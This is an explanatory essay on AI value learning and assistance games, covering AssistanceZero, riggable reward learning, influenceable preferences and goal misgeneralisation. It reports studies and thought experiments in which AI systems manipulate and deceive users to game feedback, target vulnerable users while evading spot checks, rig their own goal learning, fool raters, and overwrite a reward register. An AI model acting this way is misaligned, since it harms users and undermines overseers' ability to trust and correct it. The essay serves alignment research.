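&-\lambda_{\text{reward}}\log\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h_t)+\lambda_{\text{prev}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat p_t(\theta)\big)\\
&-\lambda_{\text{action}}\log\hat p^\phi(a^{\mathbf H}_t\mid h_t)\Big]
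\end{aligned}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The five terms do the following:

- The policy term trains the policy head to choose the actions that the search chose.
- The value term is the squared error against $G_t$, the discounted reward the players went on to receive.
- The reward term is the goal log loss. The training program can compute it because it picked the house.
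- The previous-prediction term keeps goal predictions close to $\hat p_t(\theta)$, the ones the network made when it played the game. Without it, the head tends to overfit to the houses it has seen most recently.
- The action term is the log loss for the human's actual next action.

The weight $\lambda_{\text{reward}}$ determines how strongly the network learns from its wrong guesses about the house. Unlike the $\lambda$ in the combined score, it doesn't reward the assistant for making the human easier to predict. The search chooses actions only for their effect on the shared reward.

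To choose an action, the program simulates many possible continuations of the game. At each simulated step it picks an assistant action, favouring those with a high estimated value, a high probability from the policy head or few previous trials. It draws the human's reply from the human action head and updates the state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

$$\hat r=\sum_{\theta}\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h')\,r(\theta)$$

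where $h'$ is the history after the simulated step and $r(\theta)$ is the reward that step would earn if $\theta$ were the true house. Nobody could add up $10^{400}$ terms, but the reward for one block depends only on what belongs at that location. If the network thinks a block is correct with probability $p$, its estimated reward is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. An assistant that is 90 per cent sure expects to gain 0.8 by placing the block, and one that is 30 per cent sure expects to lose 0.4. When the simulation reaches a new situation, the value head estimates the rest of the return. The program passes this estimate back to the earlier actions and finally chooses among the actions it tried most often.

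The network updates its prediction of the house after every simulated human action. The search can therefore find that it is worth waiting to see what the human does next, which a helper with only an average reward function cannot do. The reward estimate also uses the human's actions as evidence. If she places a stone block, stone probably belongs there, so the program estimates the reward for her block using the updated prediction. For the assistant's block, it uses the prediction from before her action, which gives the same result on average with less random variation.

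### Why separating prediction from action helped

AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and saved the simulated human 42 actions. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and used only the policy head, so extra computation during the game doesn't explain its lead over PPO.

Their explanation is that PPO has to learn both what the house looks like and how to help build it from one noisy signal. AssistanceZero learns about the house from the blueprint itself, which provides the correct answer for every location at every step, even when the assistant does nothing. Once the predictions are good, the search can identify useful actions before the assistant has tried them.

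Adding a prediction loss is not enough by itself. Laidlaw and colleagues also gave PPO a goal-prediction head with the same loss, and its best version then built 2.8 per cent of the house, down from 7.2 per cent without the head. PPO still had to learn by trial and error how to use the prediction, whereas AssistanceZero uses it to calculate the reward of each action. The two methods differ in other ways, including the search during training, so the comparison doesn't prove that separating prediction from action accounts for the whole difference. Without memory, AssistanceZero's contribution fell to about zero.

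### Choosing a simulated human

The assistant can only learn to interpret the human it trains with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans with real players. They had recorded five people building houses in 18 games, and an experienced player helped in half of the games. *Cross-entropy* is a simulated human's average log loss when predicting the real players' actions, here in the games where people built alone.

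| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes (%) | After 20 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward with PPO | 12.23 | 99 | 100 |
| Trained on the reward with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Best imitation model | 1.89 | 41 | 71 |
| The same model combined with planning | 1.98 | 75 | 91 |
| Real players | – | 80 | 95 |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means the model typically gave the player's action a probability of about 15 per cent. A cross-entropy of 12.23 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than guessing at random among all 20,000 actions. The model that scored 12.23 approximated Boltzmann rationality, the standard assumption in much of the work on inferring rewards. Real players were slower than this model predicted, and they chose actions to which it gave almost no probability.

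The imitation model predicted people best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated and led it into situations that no player had been in. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combined it with a search for rewarding actions that gives more weight to those a person is likely to take. The combined model was slightly worse at predicting single actions but built nearly as fast as people.

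They trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models generally did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best. At least in this game, a few hours of data from real players produced a more useful model of behaviour than assuming that people pursue their goals efficiently.

### Sixteen players

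Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an expert human and once with an imitator, in random order. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained the imitator on 10,000 simulated games without showing it the goal, then fine-tuned it on recordings of an expert helping, much as companies fine-tune language models on examples of good answers.

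Participants rated the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0 on a five-point scale of helpfulness. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several noticed that it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody had programmed it to do this, but breaking a block is evidence about the blueprint, just as pressing the switch is evidence about the plan in the off-switch game.

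The comparison probably makes AssistanceZero look somewhat better than it is. The imitator had expert data from only nine games, though Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings to improve its performance. They didn't test an assistant trained with full RLHF, because raters would find it hard to judge single actions such as a step to the left.

The training also required a true blueprint for every game and an output format that could describe any house. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) similarly objects that household robots that infer goals need a complete list of possible goals and correct goal labels for past actions. It adds that these robots ignore habits, so they can't use the time of day to predict that someone will want coffee at eight. It is unclear whether a method that works for houses would work for human values in general.

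### Inferring a partner's intentions in Overcooked

In February 2026, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues reported similar benefits from separating inference and action (*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*). They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. Both want to deliver as much soup as possible, but they may have different habits about things like who fetches the onions. The assistant has to cooperate with a partner it has never met.

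Ni and colleagues trained ten partners with randomly altered rewards to give them different habits. They grouped partners that played well together and trained one specialist policy for each group. Separate networks learned to predict the partner's intentions from a list of 44, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. If $c$ is 1 when the partner has a given intention and 0 otherwise, and $\hat c$ is the predicted probability, the loss is the *binary cross-entropy*

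$$-\big[c\log\hat c+(1-c)\log(1-\hat c)\big]$$

Each group has its own prediction network, and a general network learns from all groups. During a game, the program finds the group whose network's predictions about the new partner are closest to the general network's, and uses that group's specialist.

The baseline was a single policy trained to play well with all ten partners. The new method matched or beat it in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew as Ni and colleagues added training partners. They argue that a single policy tends to learn behaviour that is acceptable to every partner instead of learning to adapt to each one. This resembles PPO's failure in Minecraft, where doing almost nothing was easier to learn than working out what the human wanted.

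Predicting the partner's intentions worked only slightly better than predicting its six basic moves in the same system. The labels described short-term intentions, not the partners' altered rewards, and all the partners were simulated. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an assistant can adapt to a partner than that it can infer what the partner ultimately values.

### Rewarding a chatbot for learning about its user

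Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, chose the opposite approach and paid the acting system for better predictions. They trained a language model to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred one of two learning styles. A second language model, which stayed fixed, read the conversation after each exchange and estimated the probability $p_t(u^*)$ of the student's true style $u^*$. The teacher received the usual reward for good conversation plus a bonus for the improvement:

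$$r_t=9\,\big(p_{t+1}(u^*)-p_t(u^*)\big)$$

A teacher whose questions raised this probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would earn a bonus of 3.6. Another version used the logarithms of the probabilities. A third version rewarded accuracy at every turn, whether or not it had improved.

The baseline was the same kind of training without the bonus. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged which conversation in each pair was better.

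| Bonus | Wins against the baseline on personalisation (%) | On conversation quality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in probability | 75.25 | 40.25 |
| Improvement in log probability | 74 | 57.5 |
| Accuracy at every turn | 63 | 40.5 |

All three bonuses made the teaching more personal, but two of them made the conversations worse. One teacher received a bonus at every turn, so it learned to prolong its conversations.

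Wan and colleagues justify the improvement bonus as potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged if the conversation never ends or if the teacher loses the accumulated bonus when it ends. Otherwise, the bonuses add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the teacher still gains by making the student easy to classify. Their formulas for the bonus don't include this deduction.

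They also tried rewarding the teacher for making the classifier more certain, whether or not it was right, which produced what they call "controlling behavior". In one conversation, a student asked for stories but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities, apparently so that the classifier would label the student as hands-on with more certainty. The predictor that locks an agent in a cupboard to make its moves easier to forecast has the same incentive. Scoring the classifier's output against the student's true style removes the reward for creating a false impression, but designers know the true style only for simulated students.

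Later work on language models mostly rewards them for asking useful questions. *IntentRL* (2026) treats the user's full intention as a hidden state. The model asks clarifying questions before a research task begins, and each is rewarded for the value of the information it obtains. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for the utility it recovers by questioning a simulated user, and compares it with the untrained model. In one version the user stops answering after an unknown time, which should encourage the model to ask the most valuable questions first. In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for correctly predicting a user's intention and for deciding well when to consult the user's history. They report consistent improvements across three settings and three underlying models.

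### Helping without inferring a goal

Some researchers train assistants without inferring a person's goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains them to increase a person's *empowerment*, or how much her actions can influence what happens. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming assistants, using only existing text without ratings or goal labels. In tests with a simulated programmer, this method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent over a model fine-tuned on examples. The paper argues that assistants trained on an inferred reward often finish the task themselves when they should leave important decisions to the person.

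The Minecraft reward has this weakness because it counts a correct block equally whoever places it. An assistant that builds the entire house scores very well even if the player wanted to build it herself. An assistance game could account for that wish only if the designers had included it in $\Theta$. An empowering assistant would leave her free to build even if it didn't know she wanted to, but it might also leave work to a player who would rather have the house finished for her.

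## Why the score uses the other agent's initial values

An assistant can satisfy someone by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants. To keep the predictor from changing what the target agent wants, Aiyen proposes scoring it by the values that agent held at the start of the interaction.

Suppose a user values an afternoon of painting at 10 and an afternoon of television at 1. Her assistant can help her paint, which works half the time and otherwise leaves her with nothing. Or it can persuade her that television is wonderful, so that she values it at 10 and spends the afternoon watching it.

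| Assistant's plan | Expected score by her initial values | By her final values |
|---|---|---|
| Help her paint | 5 | 5 |
| Persuade her to love television | 1 | 10 |

An assistant scored by her final values will talk her out of painting. If the score uses her initial values instead, the assistant will help her paint, because changing her mind doesn't raise the value she placed on television at the start. If painting worked less than one time in ten, the assistant would score higher by switching the television on, but it still wouldn't gain by persuading her to love television.

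The prediction loss must also use the target agent's initial objectives. A predictor that had to guess final objectives could persuade every target agent to love television and then guess "television" every time. Aiyen also mentions the cruder trick of killing the user, who then can't express dissatisfaction.

### Wireheading

*Wireheading* means stimulating an agent's pleasure centres directly, so that it feels satisfied whatever happens around it. A commenter worried that a powerful AI would eventually be able to do this to its user. Aiyen answered that an AI scored by the user's initial values gains nothing from wireheading a user who approves of it only afterwards. Aiyen added that if the user approved of it beforehand, it was what she wanted, and the AI is working correctly.

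The commenter replied that the score doesn't determine what the AI will do. An AI that has never had the option of wireheading anyone has to judge that option by whatever it learned in training, which might be a goal about the stored score itself. On whether people want to be wireheaded, the commenter thought that a few care about almost nothing except their own happiness, but that most also care about other things.

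Aiyen's answer about approval beforehand overlooks that a person can have conflicting wishes at the same time. A smoker who wants to quit may still ask for a cigarette beforehand, so choosing when her values count doesn't settle which wish the AI should serve.

An AI can also get the initial values wrong. Aiyen imagines a contented Sisyphus who likes rolling a rock up a hill again and again. An AI that thinks he wants the rock to reach the top might vibrate it on the summit, so that it "arrives" many times a second. This doesn't change his values, so an AI that relies on its own estimate of his values would see nothing wrong. In training, the score uses his true values, so it would penalise the trick unless he would have preferred it and rolled the rock only because he couldn't vibrate it.

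### Learning processes an agent can rig

Any system that learns its reward function while already acting on it can have an incentive to change the person whose values it is learning. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when such a system can steer its own learning.

They describe a *learning process* by the probability $P(R\mid h)$ it gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The average reward function after that history is

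$$e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

The process is *unriggable* if the agent expects the same average reward function whatever policy it follows, starting from any point in the interaction. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push the result towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

A stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. This means that the correct reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, so that

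$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they don't affect $P(R\mid\mu)$, the probability of a reward function $R$ given an environment $\mu$.

In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Being a banker is the easier goal and yields 10, while being a doctor yields 1.

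| What the parents would answer | Type of learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the child knows this | Riggable | The child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask |
| Both the same, but the child doesn't know which | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same with either parent, but when they disagree the child's choice decides the result |

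The last case is not harmless, even though the child cannot improve its odds, as another of the paper's examples shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the goals, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

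A riggable process can even make an agent choose something that is worse by every goal it is considering. Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", and asking its mother now takes 1 point off its score. Asking its mother scores 9 by the banker goal and 0 by the doctor goal, while asking its father scores 10 and 1. The child should ask its father under either goal, but it asks its mother because this leaves it with the banker goal and a score of 9 instead of the doctor goal and a score of 1.

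### Asking parents in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid, with money to the north of the agent and a stethoscope to the south, each representing a career. The father is one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east, and each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. Until then, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. They call the second agent counterfactual. Its goal is the career the mother would name if asked, whether or not it asks her. They treated the mother's answer as correct and trained each agent 1,000 times by Q-learning.

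| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

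In the first case, the standard agent can already predict what the mother will say, but it has to hear her say it before the banker goal counts fully. In the second case, which is more worrying, the agent avoids asking because it can predict that either parent would say "doctor". As long as nobody has told it, it values the money at half of 10, so it expects to score 4.9 but actually scores −0.1.

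This is a toy problem with two goals and a dozen squares. The agents start with correct beliefs about what the parents might say, so their strange behaviour comes from the rule for learning goals, not a lack of information.

### Fixed labels and deployed predictors

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which an agent is told to maximise a reward function in an envelope. If the instruction refers to the function someone put there an hour ago, the agent's goal is uninfluenceable. If it refers to whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write its own goal and put it in. If it refers to what someone *would* have put in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, the goal is again uninfluenceable, because the agent learns nothing about what that would have been by writing a note itself.

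In Aiyen's baseline, the designers choose the target agent's objective before the predictor enters the room, so the objective is part of the environment. It satisfies the stronger condition because the predictor can affect how much it learns about the objective but not what the objective is.

A deployed predictor has no such label. It has to keep learning from what the person says and does, which its own actions will have affected. It can still try to predict her initial values by treating her later behaviour only as evidence about them, but to do this it needs to know how much it has changed that behaviour.

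Suppose a predictor estimates a 10 per cent chance that a new user originally preferred television to painting, and assumes that people name their original preference 90 per cent of the time. If it asks her without trying to persuade her and she says "television", its estimate rises to 50 per cent.

Now suppose it first plays her an hour of advertisements for television, after which 80 per cent of painters say "television". The right conclusion from that answer is

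$$\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.9}\approx0.11$$

so her answer is almost worthless as evidence. A predictor that ignores the effect of the advertisements will still conclude 0.5, and it will hear "television" far more often. Averaged over both possible answers, its estimate is 0.10 if it simply asks and about 0.41 if it advertises first. The average depends on what the predictor does, which makes the process riggable, even though the predictor is nominally estimating her initial values.

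The protection therefore depends on an accurate behaviour model that covers the effects of persuasion, and such a model can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. They conclude that designers who want an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean.

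### Training on user feedback

Companies increasingly want to train language models on feedback from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. A user gives this feedback after reading the answer, so it reflects whatever effect the answer has had on her.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses of such models. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

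Such a model is hard to catch with spot checks. An auditor who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36 per cent chance of reading none from the vulnerable ones, and an average rating over all users would hardly change if the manipulation stopped.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment is much better evidence about what this kind of training rewards than about how easily real people give in. It also doesn't test Aiyen's rule, which would have required Williams and Carroll to score each answer by what the user wanted before the conversation. A designer can look that up for a simulated user, but a thumbs-up from a real user doesn't record it.

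### People who change their minds

The rule has a drawback, because people also change their minds for good reasons. If the painter takes up the cello and loses interest in painting, an assistant scored on her initial values will keep buying her canvases. It may also score higher by discouraging her from playing the cello, since practice takes time away from painting.

One of Aiyen's readers made a similar point about whole societies, arguing that a very capable AI needs some moral flexibility because human morality has evolved. The reader asked whether an AI sent back to 1800 would be friendly if it immediately started the American Civil War to end slavery sooner, but didn't have an answer. An AI scored by the prevailing values of slaveholders at the time would have had a reason to preserve slavery.

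Using initial values causes no difficulty when a person already wants her values to change. Someone who starts an opera course hopes to enjoy opera more by the end, and if her initial objective includes that hope, an agent scores well by helping her change. Training for this would require target agents with wishes about their own future values, which XLand's formulas about spheres and floors can't express. It also wouldn't cover a change that she would have rejected in advance but later endorsed.

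Updating the baseline regularly, for example every morning, is a compromise that still lets the assistant raise tomorrow's score by persuading the user today. Helping her paint on two days is worth 5 + 5 = 10. Persuading her on the first day is worth only 1 by her values that morning, but if she still loves television the next morning, the second day is worth 10 and the total is 11. An assistant that plans even two days ahead will therefore persuade her, unless it maximizes each day's score separately.

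### Which version of a person to serve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight answers to the question of whose values should count. They model a person by a *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI's action can change $\theta$ as well as the world, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The three simplest objectives add up the same $T$ steps from different points of view:

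$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_{\theta_T}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

From left to right, these use her initial values throughout, her current values at each step, and her final values throughout.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist for as long as it continues. In his natural state he values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown the material at −100. As a conspiracy theorist he values the material at 100 and its absence at −100. Over three steps, the scores are:

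| AI's policy | By initial values | By current values | By final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Only scoring by Bob's initial values protects him, and it works because he starts in his natural state. If he already believes in conspiracies when the AI arrives, an AI following the same rule would keep him that way. If he then came to his senses by chance, the AI would draw him back in, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking him again later doesn't necessarily help, because once he is locked in he may say that he wants to stay as he is.

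Scoring by initial values can also give an AI a reason to change someone, which Aiyen wanted to prevent. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues it on his own, so his AI assistant scores well by motivating him to become one, but living as a poet makes him hate it. By his initial values, the assistant should keep encouraging him, although his own evaluation is now −10 at every step. Aiyen's rule removes the reward for changing a person's values to make them easier to satisfy, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from changing them as a side effect of satisfying the initial ones.

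The other objectives have problems of their own:

| Values that count | How the objective can fail |
|---|---|
| **Initial:** those she starts with | Locks in early views, and can leave her permanently unhappy in pursuit of an old goal |
| **Current:** those she has at each step | Pays the AI to make her easier to please |
| **Final:** those she ends with | Ignores every objection she had along the way, so even a single step of manipulation can pay |
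| **Natural:** those she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her to develop further, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| **Current, with influence forbidden:** the AI must leave the development of her values exactly as it would have been | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| **Immediate:** her current values, with the AI ignoring all later steps | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards tricks that work at once |
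| **Privileged:** those of one version of her that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the version, and pursuing its goals can still change her |
| **All versions:** the AI acts only if no version of her would have preferred inaction | Often allows nothing except inaction, as with Bob |

Carroll and colleagues argue that such choices are already implicit in existing methods. Recommender systems trained on clicks mostly resemble the current-values objective, because each click reflects the user's state at the time. Training a language model on people's retrospective ratings resembles the final-values objective, which may help explain why such models produce answers that flatter their raters. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it for a long time resembles the initial-values objective, so it has the same weakness as Aiyen's rule.

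Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem in general either. If only two steps count, Bob's AI gains nothing by influencing him, since −100 and then 100 is worse than 10 and 10. But an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the reward comes immediately and the loss of the user's trust comes later. An AI that looks further ahead may avoid it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning periods.

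Diana is the hardest case for any fixed rule. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave this example the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no formula based only on those numbers can treat them differently, and under Aiyen's rule the AI leaves both alone.

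Someone therefore has to either judge which kinds of influence are legitimate or accept an AI that does very little wherever people's past and future selves disagree. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

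## From simulated agents to people

The designers of a simulated agent can look up its objective, but nobody can look up a person's. If $\ell$ is again the prediction loss, the predictor's average loss on people is its average loss on simulated agents plus some difference $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}[\ell]+\Delta$$

Training lowers the first term on the right. Computing $\Delta$ would require knowing the true objectives of at least some people. A predictor that is correct for 95 per cent of simulated agents might be correct for 94 per cent of people or for only 30 per cent, and the training results would look the same.

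OpenAI's robot hand controller, the comparison Aiyen liked, didn't have this problem, because engineers could watch the real hand and see whether it worked. A mistake about what a person wants can stay hidden even after the predictor acts on it. If the predictor wrongly concludes that a smoker wants to keep smoking and brings her cigarettes, she will probably smoke them, which would make the conclusion look correct.

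### People may not have a utility function

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on Aiyen's post, pointed out that people don't have utility functions. Suppose someone prefers painting to watching television, watching television to practising the cello, and practising the cello to painting. No utility function can represent these preferences, because painting would have to score higher than itself. A predictor that can only output utility functions will still output one for this person, and it will look as definite as the ones it outputs for agents that have them.

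Some alignment researchers propose looking for the utility function that a person's behaviour serves best, without assuming that she serves it perfectly. They would weight each candidate $U$ by

$$P(U)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr\big[\text{a random policy does at least as well as hers by } U\big]}$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$. The numerator favours simple utility functions, and the denominator favours those by which she does much better than chance.

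Suppose one random policy in 1,000 would obtain as many cigarettes as the smoker does, while nine in ten would protect her lungs at least as well as she does. If the two goals are equally simple, "she wants to smoke" gets a weight of 1,000 and "she wants to be healthy" gets 1.1, so the method favours smoking by 900 to 1. Its proponents acknowledge that people may be bad at pursuing the goals they would endorse, in which case the method would return a goal they wouldn't endorse. They think it more likely that people come close enough to maximising something, and they would like to test this, but a test on people needs some other way of finding out what they want.

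### Too weak to learn, too strong to train

rvnnt, who had objected to rewarding an AI for predicting people, also raised a dilemma about how it could be trained safely. A predictor too weak to model people can't learn what they value. One strong enough to model them may be unsafe to train, since it would become capable before anyone had aligned it. Designers would therefore have to keep it weak in simulation, for example by limiting its number of parameters, and let it become more capable in the real world. But the real world has no built-in reward function. rvnnt asked what would score the predictor there, and how designers would get from the small model to the large one.

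Aiyen answered that a predictor that had properly learned how to learn values could use that skill to guide its further learning. Even if its model of human values stayed fixed, it could keep learning about the world, using that model for its score. rvnnt took this to mean building a powerful AI with an imperfect, unchangeable model $V$ of human values and letting it grow into a superintelligence that maximised $V$. This seemed to rvnnt "an obviously terrible idea", and rvnnt wondered whether there had been a misunderstanding.

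rvnnt's objection is convincing if $V$ is fixed. Suppose $V$ gives a point for every day on which the user doesn't complain. An AI that knows little about the world might earn its points by making tea and fixing the heating. Once it understands telephones, it can earn the same points by disconnecting hers.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why this can happen to a system that plans with two learned models. One model predicts what each action will lead to, and the other, $V$, predicts how much reward that outcome is worth. Improving the first model usually makes the system more competent, but if $V$ is systematically biased, the system becomes more competent at pursuing the wrong goal, which can make it more dangerous.

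If the predictor instead keeps revising $V$, its safety depends on whether its method of learning values works on people, and nobody can measure $\Delta$, the difference that determines this. Its later evidence would also come from people it had already influenced.

User feedback could fill the gap left by the missing score. Byrnes discusses a plan of this kind in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The plan lets people report how satisfied they are and uses their reports to adjust the AI's reward function over time. With $\phi$ for the adjustable part of the reward function and $F$ for user feedback, it amounts to

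$$\max_{\phi}\;F(\pi_\phi)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}J_{r_\phi}(\pi)$$

The AI learns the policy $\pi_\phi$ that maximizes the current reward function $r_\phi$, and an outer process changes $\phi$ to make users happier with the result. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of learning, but Byrnes expects the plan to fail.

One weakness is that feedback measures how the result looks to the user. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people trained by rating its attempts to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. An outer process that maximises $F$ would adjust the reward function to encourage this trick.

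rvnnt's dilemma is less severe if some predictors are good enough to model people but too weak to be dangerous. Language models suggest that such predictors can exist for everyday wishes, because they learned to interpret ordinary requests while they were still incompetent at many other tasks. Wishes that people would form only after long reflection are harder, since even a very clever person can't fully describe them. Designers would have to teach these to an AI before it became too capable to correct.

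### The number in the memory register

Even a perfect score in training doesn't determine what goal a system ends up with. In an example from Byrnes, the training simulation runs on a server. At the end of each episode, the program calculates how well things went for the target agent, judged by that agent's initial values, and stores the result in memory register 7. The predictor's learned goal might be for the target agent to do well or for register 7 to hold a high number.

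| What the predictor does | Value if it wants the target agent to do well | Value if it wants a high number in register 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the right fruit | 1 | 1 |
| Fetches the wrong fruit | 0 | 0 |
| Writes 1,000,000 into the register | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In a secure simulation, only the first two actions are possible, and a predictor with either goal fetches the right fruit. Both get the same score, so training on the score can't favour one goal over the other. The two predictors behave differently only when they become capable enough to reach the register.

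Aiyen compared the predictor to AlphaGo, which never draws smiley faces on the board because it gets no reward for doing so. But AlphaGo can only place stones, while a more capable predictor would gain options it had never tried in training.

Aiyen also suggested that a predictor inclined to hack the simulation might do so during training, which would help designers catch the problem, although it might instead hide the inclination. Byrnes doubted that designers could train the predictor not to hack, because if it can alter the computer's memory, it can also alter or delete the penalty for hacking.

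Designers could get around this by keeping the real score on another machine, giving the simulation a fake register that the predictor can overwrite, and penalising the predictor for touching it. This would discourage a predictor that aimed for a high number in the fake register. But if the predictor aimed for a high number on the other machine, the penalty would have no effect, because it would still behave perfectly in training. Wherever designers put the real score, training still depends on a number that the predictor might learn to maximise.

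A learned goal can also be unrelated to the score. Byrnes compared this to people who carry a rabbit's foot for luck. Neither evolution nor their surroundings made it useful, but they came to value it by coincidence.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways a system that behaved well in training can fail in a new situation. In *capability misgeneralisation* it becomes incompetent. In *goal misgeneralisation* it remains competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

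In one experiment, an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. There were always more boxes than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave it more keys than boxes. With ten keys and three boxes, for example, three keys would be enough, but the agent went on skilfully collecting keys it couldn't use.

A predictor's goal could go wrong in the same way. If the target agent is the only other moving object in every training room, "help the target agent" and "help whatever moves" lead to the same actions. In a real house, a predictor with the second goal might try to help the cat. This error would be easy to notice and correct. Learning to help people get what they ask for would be a more serious error, because in training this almost always coincides with helping them get what they want.

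A user notices capability misgeneralisation more easily than goal misgeneralisation, because a predictor that misunderstands what she wants keeps bringing her things she has no use for. A predictor with a misgeneralised goal could understand her perfectly and score well whenever designers tested its predictions.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Critics of value learning have long argued that a very capable AI will understand human values anyway, just as it will understand physics and engineering, and that the hard part is making it care about them. If so, the prediction loss trains an ability the AI would have gained without it, and alignment depends entirely on the assistance reward.

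An early version of the dispute concerned Bill Hibbard's proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then use the result as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such values would cover everything within reach in tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and certainly wouldn't be fooled by a smiley face.

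Readers still disagree about what Yudkowsky meant in this exchange. Some take him to mean that the machine would learn that Hibbard wanted happy people but would have no reason to act on that. Others think he doubted that a machine could learn such a complicated concept from examples. They can cite a 2008 essay in which he wrote that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data can fully define.

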